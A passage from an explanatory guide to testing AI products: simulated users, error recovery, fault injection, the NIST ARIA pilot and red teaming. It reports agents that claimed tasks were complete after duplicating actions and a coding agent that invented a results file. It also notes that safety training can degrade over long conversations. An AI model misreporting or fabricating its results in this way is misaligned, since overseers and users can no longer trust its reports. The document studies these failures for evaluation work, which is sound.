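The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user was also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points across difficulty levels, against 11.7 for the first. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between the four countries weren't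 statistically significant, but the simulated user was as inaccurate for young Indian participants as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A shop that tests its assistant with one simulated user could miss the customers the assistant serves worst. Telling a model to imitate their dialect may only add stereotypes, so recruiting some of them for a user trial is safer.

### When the simulated user breaks the rules

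A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. Jain and Sandhu wrote a checklist for each of 375 tasks, with items such as whether the user waited for questions and pursued the right goal. The user failed if it missed any item, which happened in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded.

The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too soon. One simulated customer gave his name and phone number in his first message, though he was instructed to wait until the agent asked. Giving information early barely changed how often the agent passed, but in successful conversations it reduced the agent's tool calls by about one on average. If a test is meant to check whether the agent asks the right questions, the agent may get credit for questions it never had to ask.

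More serious faults by the simulated user were rarer. When the user pursued the wrong goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 52 percentage points. In one telecom conversation, the simulated customer said he was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so.

A simulated user that follows its instructions doesn't necessarily behave like a real person. Many real customers give their name in the first message, which would count as a violation here. The checklist also has limits, because the same model wrote the items and graded the conversations, and only one researcher checked a sample. In the telecom tasks, where a program could verify the user's actions, the user did not take a necessary action in 54 conversations, and 23 of those passed the whole checklist.

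Price did not reliably predict quality. The most expensive simulated user cost about 18 cents per conversation and followed its instructions less often than one that cost under 2 cents. A small shop would pay roughly $6 to $184 to simulate the customer's side of 1,000 conversations.

### What simulation is good for

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. A shop can run 500 conversations overnight, change one line of the assistant's instructions and run them again. No group of paid participants could do that every day. A simulated user can also play an angry customer for hours, which would be unpleasant for people.

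Comparing two versions of an assistant is safer than relying on absolute scores, as long as the simulated user stays the same. If the simulated user raises both scores by ten points, the difference between them is still right. The comparison fails when the simulation raises one version's score more than the other's. For example, if a shop's new assistant is much better at asking which item a customer means, a simulated customer who always names the item in her first message will make the two versions look equal, and the shop may discard a real improvement.

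To guard against this, testers can repeat an important comparison with a second simulated user that runs on another company's model. If the results agree, they are more credible, but both models may be too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking whether the same version still wins. Testers should also read some transcripts for mistakes by the simulated user and report those separately from the product's own failures.

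### Long conversations and harms that build up

Conversations with some products last much longer than a refund requires. People talk to companion chatbots, and to general ones such as ChatGPT, for hours a day or over many months.

In an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. Testers would miss this failure if they sent each dangerous request in a new conversation.

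OpenAI then built tests of difficult long conversations. In October 2025 it said that an updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in them. The company designed and scored these tests itself, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. Even a small failure rate would matter in a product with so many users.

Testers can check for this weakness by placing the same message at different points in a conversation. For the refund assistant, they could make the same forbidden claim in the first message, after 20 ordinary messages and after 100, with several trials of each. If the assistant refuses less often in longer conversations, length is weakening the safeguard. The earlier messages should be harmless, because gradual pressure to break a rule is a red-team attack, and testers couldn't separate its effect from that of length.

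Other harms may not appear in any single reply. A companion chatbot might always be kind and never give dangerous advice, while its user gradually stops seeing friends. A grader that judges one message at a time would pass every reply. Testing with a simulated user doesn't help much either, because a simulated user has no real friendships that the chatbot could affect.

Measuring such effects requires real people and time. In 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT combined an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of users, and followed nearly 1,000 people in a four-week trial. The heaviest users tended to report more emotional dependence on the chatbot. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the dependence, because people who were already isolated may have talked to the chatbot more. To test whether it did, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different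 amounts of use, or to different versions of the product, and compare how they are doing months later.

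## Testing recovery from errors

AI products make mistakes, and the systems around them break down, so testers also need to find out what happens next. Suppose the invented refund assistant pays $45 for the toaster when the customer wanted $60 for the kettle. A full recovery has five steps:

1. **Notice the error.** The assistant or the customer realises that the refund went to the wrong order.
2. **Find its source.** The assistant took "the silver one" to mean the toaster.
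3. **Undo or contain it.** The assistant cancels the toaster refund, or at least makes no more payments until it knows what went wrong.
4. **Tell the user.** The customer learns what happened and what she will see on her bank statement.
5. **Finish the task.** The assistant refunds $60 for the kettle.

Testers can score each step separately. An assistant that makes the kettle payment but leaves the toaster refund in place has finished the task without undoing the error. If it corrects both payments but doesn't tell the customer, she has to work out the changes on her bank statement herself. Code can check the payments, but it can't check whether the assistant found the cause and explained it honestly.

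### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for reversing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The refund assistant's edit to a note in the shop's database can probably meet all three. A refund fails the last condition once the money reaches the customer.

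The shop can still ask for the money back. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions "compensatable", because a second action can offset the first without erasing it. But if the assistant emails one customer's address to another, the recipient will still know the address whatever the assistant sends next.

It isn't always obvious how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five levels of reversibility, with help from AI. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, again with AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the originals. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

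Undoing an error can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits someone else had made since. A tester should therefore make a legitimate change after the error and check that it survives the repair.

### Fault injection

Natural errors are too irregular for a controlled test, so testers often cause errors on purpose, which they call fault injection. For the refund assistant, the fault might be:

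- **A failed tool call.** The order lookup returns an error message.
- **Plausible but wrong data.** The lookup works but gives a purchase date in the future. The data must contain some clue like this, because no assistant could detect a wrong date that looked entirely normal.
- **A mistaken earlier turn.** The trial starts partway through a conversation in which the assistant has already confirmed the wrong item.

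The tester inserts the fault at a fixed point, such as the first call to the refund tool. Message numbers don't work well because one conversation may reach the refund in the third message and another in the eighth. The tester then runs the same scenario several times with the fault and several times without it. The results of 20 trials of each might be:

| | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
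| Customer received her $60 | 19 | 18 |
| Average number of tool calls | 4 | 7 |
| Trials with an extra payment | 0 | 5 |

A tester who looked only at the first row would conclude that the fault hardly mattered. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an invoice-recording task. Agents already had a high success rate, but a program that checked before each retry still reduced duplicate entries.

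The recovery rate is the number of trials in which the product recovered from an error, divided by the number in which an error occurred. Testers leave out trials where the error never occurred, for example because the assistant didn't call the refund tool. They must also decide what counts as recovery. If the payment service is down all day, the right response is to stop and tell the customer.

### A refund that times out

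Suppose the assistant asks the payment service to refund $60 for the kettle. The service pays, but its reply gets lost, and the assistant sees only "request timed out". It would see the same message if the refund had never gone through, or if the service was slow and would pay 90 seconds later. The table shows how much the customer would receive in each case:

| What the assistant does | Refund never went through | Refund went through | Refund goes through 90 seconds later |
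|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Retries at once | $60 | $120 | $120 |
| Quickly checks the payment records and retries if it finds no refund | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| Retries with the same key | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The key in the last row is an idempotency key, a unique label that the assistant attaches to its first request and to every retry. The payment service acts on each key only once, however many times the request arrives.

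A tester needs all three cases, because an assistant that always retried would get a perfect score if the refund never went through in any trial.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials of this kind with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents worked with six simulated services, such as email and billing, and a program counted what each service had done. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six leading models repeated it in 0.5% of trials, because they usually checked first. When the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%. Waiting didn't help much, because the agents didn't know how long to wait. In all 123 trials where an agent waited at least a minute before retrying, it still duplicated the action.

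Li then let the agents attach a key to any action that would otherwise be unsafe to repeat. They did so in 98% of trials, and the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents rarely noticed the duplicates they made, and they reported that the task was complete in 90% of the trials with duplicates.

A key works only if the agent reuses it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 reused the valid key every time.

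These studies show what agents do after a timeout, but not how often timeouts happen. Li's simulated billing service also made refunds safe to repeat, so the duplicates were mostly actions like sending emails and publishing posts. The shop could get similar protection if its refund tool rejected any payment that would take the total refunded above the order price. This would stop a second $60 refund for the kettle, but not a second $20 refund if the customer was owed only $20.

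### Visible and hidden faults

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared visible faults, which produce an error message, with hidden faults, which agents have to detect because the reply looks normal but has wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault. Each fault was either visible or hidden, and either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

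The researchers tested nine models, with and without a warning that tools might fail and advice on what to do. These are the success rates of two of them:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
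| Hidden, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the warning, the nine models recovered from an average of 81% of the visible temporary faults but 28% of the hidden ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% for visible faults and 18% for hidden ones. Larger open models were much better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovery.

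The warning helped, but Zhu and colleagues used it only in trials with faults, so we can't tell from the study whether it makes agents distrust good data. A refund assistant that questioned every correct order record would annoy a lot of customers. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

### How the error message arrives

A product can pass the same error to its model in different ways. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models on errors that called for retrying, correcting the request, or stopping to tell the user.

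Error messages normally reach the model as the tool's reply. In that form, five of the first six models retried after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note in the user's message, those five models almost always retried.

But removing the failed call made some models keep going when they should have given up. After an error that no retry could fix, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 95% of the time with the ordinary message and 2% of the time with the failed call removed. It gave up every time when the researchers kept the failed call and added the note as a new user message. Both versions of the note included a sentence of advice.

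The researchers also tried the new-message version on a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent invented a results file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. These percentages are rough because there were only six tasks per model. On Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the note raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points when faults were visible, but it had no measurable effect on another test, which judged the final result of longer tasks.

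For temporary errors, the note told the model that a retry "is expected to succeed". This would be bad advice after a refund times out, because the refund may have gone through and a retry could issue it twice. Woo and colleagues say the advice should apply only to actions that are safe to repeat.

### Finding the mistaken turn

When a conversation goes wrong, the cause may lie several messages back. Suppose a customer has four orders, and the assistant has noted that the item she wants to return cost less than $50 and that she bought it this month. Only the toaster fits, but she says that isn't it. At least one of the notes must be wrong. The assistant now estimates how likely each remaining order is:

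| Order | Probability | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle, $60, this month | 60% | Price |
| Mugs, $40, last month | 30% | Date |
| Coffee machine, $180, last month | 10% | Price and date |

The probability that a note is wrong is the total probability of the orders it rules out. This gives 70% for the price and 40% for the date. The figures add up to more than 100% because both notes could be wrong at once.

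In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) use this calculation to decide whether to keep an earlier interpretation, check it with the user or discard it. They tested it on a guessing game in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions. When they made the assistant misread half the answers, the interpretation the method ranked most suspect was in fact a misreading in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method.

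They also let Llama 3.1 8B play freely and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, the method needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for the best simpler method and 41.8 for starting again. The model was poor at finding its own mistakes. When every suspected mistake was checked with the user, choosing the suspects by calculation took 41% fewer exchanges than letting Llama choose them. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so a leading model might be much better at this.

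The method needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one, which a shop has in the customer's order history. It also assumes that users don't change their minds, though customers often do. Starting again may be good enough for a short refund chat. In a test based on requests such as hotel searches, starting again took 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the new method.

### Natural errors

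Li, Zhu, Woo and their colleagues used artificial faults, so their results may not carry over to mistakes that products make on their own. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 natural errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop software. Two models marked the errors, and three researchers checked each one.

The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. The rate was 55% on the main set of computer tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. In 172 cases the agent recovered without any sign that it had recognised the error, so a tester who relied on the agent explicitly acknowledging its error would miss many recoveries.

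Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none. This suggests that partial recovery helps little, though easier tasks probably also have errors that are easier to fix.

### Comparing recovery rates

A product's recovery rate on its own errors can be a misleading basis for comparison, as two of the models in Duan and colleagues' study show:

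| | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 (66%) | 117 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 (61%) | 106 |

Claude had the higher recovery rate, but Kimi left fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer to begin with. The errors may also differ in difficulty. If a product often makes small slips and corrects them, its recovery rate will be high. When its developers fix the cause of those slips, only the hard errors remain and the rate falls, even though the product has improved.

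A fairer test gives every product the same errors. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experts locate the decisive mistakes in failed runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers replayed each run up to the mistake, or up to five steps beyond it, then had the agent under test take over.

Qwen3-VL-Plus, made by the researchers' employer, Alibaba, detected 65% of the errors. It completed 55% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 34% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1 detected 34% of the errors and completed 23% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 11% when it took over five steps later. When the researchers paired GPT-5.1 with a second model, Jedi-7B, the pair detected about as many errors as GPT-5.1 alone but completed 56% of the tasks when it took over immediately. GPT-5.1's low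 completion rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well it recovers. Testers also need to know how often each product completes the same tasks without the error.

Bu and colleagues also found that the errors in existing training data were mostly simple and immediately obvious, while agents' natural errors more often involved bad plans and became apparent several steps later. A refund assistant might handle every failed tool call correctly and still do badly because it misunderstood what the customer wants.

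### Does recovery follow a law?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that a simple formula predicts how well agents recover. They first calculate an efficiency score:

efficiency = success rate / (1 + 0.5 × cost)

Cost is the amount of text the agent processes and writes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then predict the agent's "regret", which is how much worse it does than the best possible method of recovery:

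regret ≈ 10 × (1 − efficiency)

The 10 comes from giving each step 10% less weight than the one before. For five recovery methods, the predictions were within 5% of the reported results. Predicted regret was 6.88 for the worst method, against a reported 7.17, and 1.86 for the best, against a reported 1.87.

The last figure, 1.87, is a problem. Nobody knows the best possible method, so the researchers define regret relative to the best method they tested, and that method's regret should therefore be about 0.

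The derivation also assumes that an agent's loss is proportional to 1 − efficiency, which is most of what it is meant to prove. Both sides of the comparison depend on failures and cost, so they should agree to some extent. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that using the same reference method throughout may explain part of the close fit, and they haven't repeated the test with another method. They tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

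The results support a weaker claim, that methods which succeed more often at lower cost leave less damage, but this is almost true by definition. The score also has no separate term for side effects, so it might not penalise an assistant that quickly refunded the kettle twice.

### Designing for repair

Some repairs are possible only if the developers have planned for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that the ability to reverse earlier decisions was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

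A cancel button for refunds works only if the shop waits a while before sending each refund. Testers should check that a cancelled refund never goes out, even if the customer cancels in the last minute of the wait.

Asking people to confirm only actions that are hard to undo may not save many questions, though it seems sensible because people get careless when they have to confirm too many things. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of this rule, with an added safeguard against data leaks, to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. It would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a rule that required approval before every change.

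People also need to see what has already happened. *Task-State Governance* proposes a preview that shows which steps an undo command will reverse and which it can't. The shop's preview might show that the toaster refund will be cancelled but the confirmation email has already been sent. Google PAIR recommends letting users report problems beside results that look correct, as well as beside error messages. Otherwise, a customer who got the wrong refund would have nowhere to report it, because the assistant would count the refund as successful and show no error message.

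When the assistant can't tell what happened, it can hand the case to an employee. In Li's study, the leading models asked a simulated operator for help with 87% of the failed or uncertain actions they couldn't check, and duplicated only 13% of those actions. When they could check, they relied on records that didn't yet show requests in progress, and duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that were unsafe to repeat. The operator could see what had happened, and the shop's employee would need access to the payment service's records to do the same.

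Handing over every error would waste the employee's time, since agents fix many of them within a few steps. Duan and colleagues built a program to predict which errors an agent won't fix, and it identified 59% to 75% of them, depending on the model. They didn't test whether intervening in those cases helped. When a customer might be refunded twice, the shop shouldn't wait to see whether the assistant recovers. A tester can make the refund tool time out, let the assistant hand over the case, and check whether the customer gets exactly one refund when the employee has only the information on her screen.

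## What the methods show on the same product

Most studies test an AI product with only one method. If a red team finds serious faults in one product and a user trial finds few in another, the difference may come from the products or the methods. To find out which, testers need to use several methods on the same product. NIST (2025) did this in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

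### The ARIA pilot

Five organisations submitted seven applications built on language models, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application performed one or more of three harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones:

- **TV information.** The chatbot discusses a series without revealing spoilers. This represents products that hold private or dangerous information.
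- **Meal planning.** The chatbot suggests meals that fit the user's allergies and preferences. This represents the risks of personalised products, such as harmful bias.
- **Travel planning.** The chatbot helps to plan a trip. This represents products that confidently state false information.

A TV chatbot that refuses to name the actors' other shows violates its guardrails, as does one that gives away an ending.

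In the fixed-prompt test, which NIST calls model testing, an engineer typically ran a script of three prompts about TV, eight about meals or five about travel. In the TV script, the user says they don't want spoilers for *Friends* beyond a certain episode in season 4, then asks about Chandler's love interests. This is a good test because his romance with Monica begins soon after that episode.

Red teamers had instructions to "break" the guardrails, for example by getting the meal planner to include an allergen or the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers were ordinary users who first chatted about any topic they liked, then planned their own meal or trip, or asked about a series, until they felt they had what they needed.

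Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 of the resulting dialogues. Among other things, they judged whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, whether its information was out of date, and whether the conversation seemed natural. The red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Field testers rated the chatbot's helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

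### One application, three different scores

NIST published example risk scores for three of the applications. Zero is the best score and 10 the worst:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | **2.88** | 2.36 |
| TV chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | **4.29** |
| Meal planner | **6.30** | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method gave the worst score to one of the applications. A developer who used only fixed prompts would have thought the travel planner nearly faultless, and one who used only field testing would have missed whatever went wrong with the meal planner's prompts.

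*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real requests for meal plans.

The detailed scores count against the first explanation. Annotators also scored the field testers' conversations with the meal planner, giving them 3.56, far better than the 6.30 they gave the fixed prompts. On whether the application worked as claimed, they gave the fixed prompts 9.00 and field testing 1.88. Users' inattention can't explain these gaps, because the annotators gave all four scores.

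The prompts themselves seem a more likely cause. Several read like mid-conversation replies, such as a question about whether the ingredients should have included cheese. Greenberg and colleagues describe the prompting as single-turn, which suggests that the script may have sent each prompt in a new conversation. If so, the meal planner had no recipe to discuss. Testers could check this by resending the prompts in one continuous conversation.

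The TV chatbot's results show a different pattern. Field testers typically reported no spoilers but gave the chatbot middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Annotators recorded guardrail violations in some of the field conversations. Both groups could be right if the chatbot often withheld harmless information, because annotators counted that as a violation, while testers were asked only about spoilers.

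### Combining the scores

NIST also gives each application a single overall score. Greenberg and colleagues explain the calculation, which they call a measurement tree:

1. Convert every answer to a number from 0 to 10.
2. Average the answers to each question.
3. Average the questions, keeping the annotators' scores separate from the testers' own. For the field testers' questionnaires, use the median (the middle value) instead of the mean.
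4. Average the annotators' score and the testers' score to get one figure for each method. The fixed prompts have only an annotators' score, because no person was using the application.
5. Take the highest of the three methods' scores.

The last step has a large effect:

| Application | Highest score (NIST's rule) | Mean of the three | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 2.88 | 1.99 | 2.36 |
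| TV chatbot | 4.29 | 3.38 | 3.55 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 4.16 | 3.39 |

Under NIST's rule, the meal planner's overall score depends only on the eight fixed prompts, not on anything the red teamers or field testers found, so faulty prompts would make the score faulty too.

The less visible choice to use the median rather than the mean also affects the results. The TV chatbot's five questionnaire scores from field testing were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46 instead of 4.29, slightly better than the red-teaming score of 3.55. Red teaming would then have produced the worst score for two of the three applications, and field testing for none.

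Taking the highest score makes sense when one bad result should be enough to worry a developer, because an average would let good results in ordinary use offset a leak of customers' addresses. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. If an application's true score is 3 on all three methods, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will average about 3.8.

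GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, as saying that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system's performance. The measurement tree lets readers trace the overall score back to individual questions, which is probably its most useful feature.

A shop should convert its test results to the same unit before combining them. Suppose a user trial of the invented refund assistant leaves 5% of honest customers with a wrong refund, and a red team succeeds in 15% of its attempts. Averaging these rates would not be useful, because one is a share of customers and the other a share of attempts. If the shop serves 1,000 honest customers a month and expects 20 fraud attempts as skilled as the red team's, it can expect about 50 wrong refunds from mistakes and three from fraud. It can multiply each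 number by the average loss to compare them in money. A leaked address has no obvious price, so the shop should report leaks separately.

### How reliable the scores are

NIST warns against comparing the example applications with one another because each performed a different task, so the scores don't show that the meal planner is worse than the travel planner. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for uncertainty. This also weakens comparisons between methods on one application, especially when the scores are as close as the travel planner's 2.88 and 2.36.

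The pilot scores that Greenberg and colleagues report come from only 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions, and they caution that the meal planner's worst results came from small samples. Only two annotators judged the quality of the chatbots' content, making 65 annotations in the whole pilot. Their scores for low-value information in field testing were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications. Because the applications had such different tasks, these similar scores may reflect how the annotators used the question more than how the chatbots behaved.

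The questions annotators answered also varied by method. For example, they judged how natural the conversation was only in red teaming and field testing. Some of the gap between the fixed prompts and the other methods may therefore come from the choice of questions.

Agreement on what counts as a violation was another difficulty. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei describes a process in which annotators receive training, apply the scheme, give feedback and calibrate their judgements, and then have their work checked. NIST reports the guardrail verdicts from uncalibrated and calibrated annotation separately:

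| Verdict | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Among the clear verdicts, the share of violations fell from 29% in the uncalibrated set to 18% in the calibrated set. The treatment of unclear cases could explain nearly all of the drop. If every unclear case had counted as "no violation", the uncalibrated share would have been 19%. The two sets also differ in size and may cover different dialogues, so the drop doesn't establish that uncalibrated annotators report too many violations. A fairer test would have the same annotators judge the same dialogues before and after calibration.

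### Other comparisons and later work

A few other studies have used more than one method on the same product. The Oxford study's medical chatbots, Zhou and colleagues' customer-service agent and the coffee company's ordering agent generally looked better in automated tests than when people used them or reviewed their conversations. The ARIA meal planner, however, did worst on a script. A shop therefore has to run some tests with people to find out whether its own automated tests score too high or too low, rather than just subtracting a few points from the automated score.

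In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both helped to write ARIA's evaluation plan, argue that scripted tests remove the variety in how people use AI. User studies capture that variety, they say, but are usually too small and too different from one another to compare. Schwartz and Waters propose giving commercial AI products to large online panels, whose members would describe how they used the product, adapted it or gave up on it. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes a six-stage process that links the concerns of the people affected to test design and later monitoring. Both proposals are plans for gathering evidence, so they can't yet show which methods work best.

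NIST has shifted towards helping others run such tests. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described ARIA's role as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems, and in September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. A separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from several kinds of test.

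### The four methods compared

ARIA did not include conversations with simulated users or deliberate tests of recovery, so comparing all four methods requires separate studies of different products. The ratings below are therefore judgements. None of the studies measured the cost of each fault found, so the cost row is based on the time or money needed to run the tests.

| | Scenario evaluation | Human-in-the-loop testing | Red teaming | Multi-turn stress tests |
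|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | Good if the grader is sound. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. | Good at finding unexpected errors. Reviewers confirmed 23 defects that the coffee company's release check missed. | Good at finding specific violations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues usually can't tell how common they are in normal use. | Good at finding errors that single messages hide. GPT-4.1's coding score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 when instructions arrived in pieces. |
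| **Consistency** | Good with repeated trials. GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks once but only about 25% eight times out of eight. | Weak, because each transcript records one run. Two similar descriptions of a brain bleed got opposite advice, but only by chance did the study include both. | Good if the team repeats its attacks. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. | Good with repeated trials. Laban and colleagues found that splitting instructions raised unreliability by 112%. |
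| **Recoverability** | Good only with injected faults. Li's six leading agents repeated an action still in progress in 56% of trials. | User trials show whether people catch errors. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. | Limited unless the team continues after a successful attack, as in the OWASP manual's persistence phase. | Good for misunderstandings. Repeating all the facts at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. |
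| **Cost** | Low once the scenarios exist. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks. | High. The Oxford study needed seven doctors and three pilot studies, as well as about £2,900 for participants. | Varies. Anthropic's automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while its bug bounties ran for weeks or months. | Low. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. |
| **Repeatability** | High but imperfect. Rabanser and colleagues saw outcomes vary between identical runs even at temperature zero. | Moderate. Two experts judging emotional support had kappas from 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the quality judged. | Low unless the instructions stay fixed. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with examples in the instructions and 14.4% without. | Moderate. Changing the simulated user moved an agent's score by nearly nine percentage points. |
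| **Realism** | Depends on the scenarios. ARIA's meal planner scored 6.30 on fixed prompts but 2.80 with field testers. | High in user trials, which showed that people often ignored a medical chatbot's correct suggestions. Lower in expert review, which can't show what users do next. | High for attackers if the methods are plausible, but low for ordinary customers, who aren't trying to cause failures. | Moderate. Zhou and colleagues' agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. |

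## Running the methods during design

A test result is most useful while the team can still change what it tested. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 19 people who work on products built on language models. One said that when findings arrive late in development, everyone decides to launch and "deal with it later", and the known faults stay in the product.

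Early results can go unused too. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked colleagues what they would do about a low score for groundedness (how well answers match the source documents), and their firmest plan was to watch for trends. The researchers suggest writing down, for each part of a product, the most likely failure, how the team will detect it and what the team can adjust. For the invented refund assistant's order lookup, the entries might be "picks the wrong order", "code compares the refund with the order" and "make the assistant name the item before it pays".

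### From idea to release

Each method informs different decisions, so the shop should use it while those decisions are still open:

| Stage | Method | Decisions it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Written scenarios, and an employee posing as the assistant | The refund rules, and whether the shop needs a chatbot |
| First prototype | Expert review | The assistant's instructions, and what counts as a failure |
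| Every later change | Scenario runs | Whether to keep the change |
| Tools connected | Multi-turn and recovery tests | How the tools work, and when the assistant must confirm |
| Permissions settled but changeable | Red teaming | What the assistant may read and pay |
| Interface drafted | User trials | Wording, buttons and the employee's approval screen |

While the shop is defining the task and has no assistant to test, an employee can play the part. Suppose someone trying this simulated version wants to return a gift, and the rules don't specify whether the refund goes to her or the buyer. At this stage, the shop can fix the problem by adding one sentence to the rules. After launch, it would also have to change the refund tool and the tests, and perhaps correct some payments.

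A team needs test requests for its first working prototype before it has customers. Husain has a model write them by combining features, situations and types of user, as he did for Rechat's assistant for estate agents. The test data has to fit the situation, because a request meant to find no homes is useless if the database contains a match. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* suggests a few hundred inputs, some with missing or wrong information. It also recommends that real users, or someone who can speak for them, help judge the answers.

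From then on, the shop reruns its scenarios after every change. It should change one thing at a time, because if it changed both the prompt and the model and its score fell, it wouldn't know which change to undo. Girme and colleagues vary only the prompt, then only the model.

These runs can be cheap. Red Hat, a software company, built an assistant that helps employees replace old laptops. It tests the assistant when code changes are proposed and also every night. At a leading model's prices, a run with 20 generated conversations and a few fixed ones would cost about $0.64. Some faults appeared only in the nightly runs, after batches of 100 or 200 conversations had passed. The team attributes this to the varying load on the model.

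Multi-turn and recovery tests become informative once the assistant has tools that can fail. If a test shows that a refund gets paid twice when the first request times out, the shop may still be able to choose a payment service that accepts idempotency keys, which let the service recognize a repeated request and avoid paying it again.

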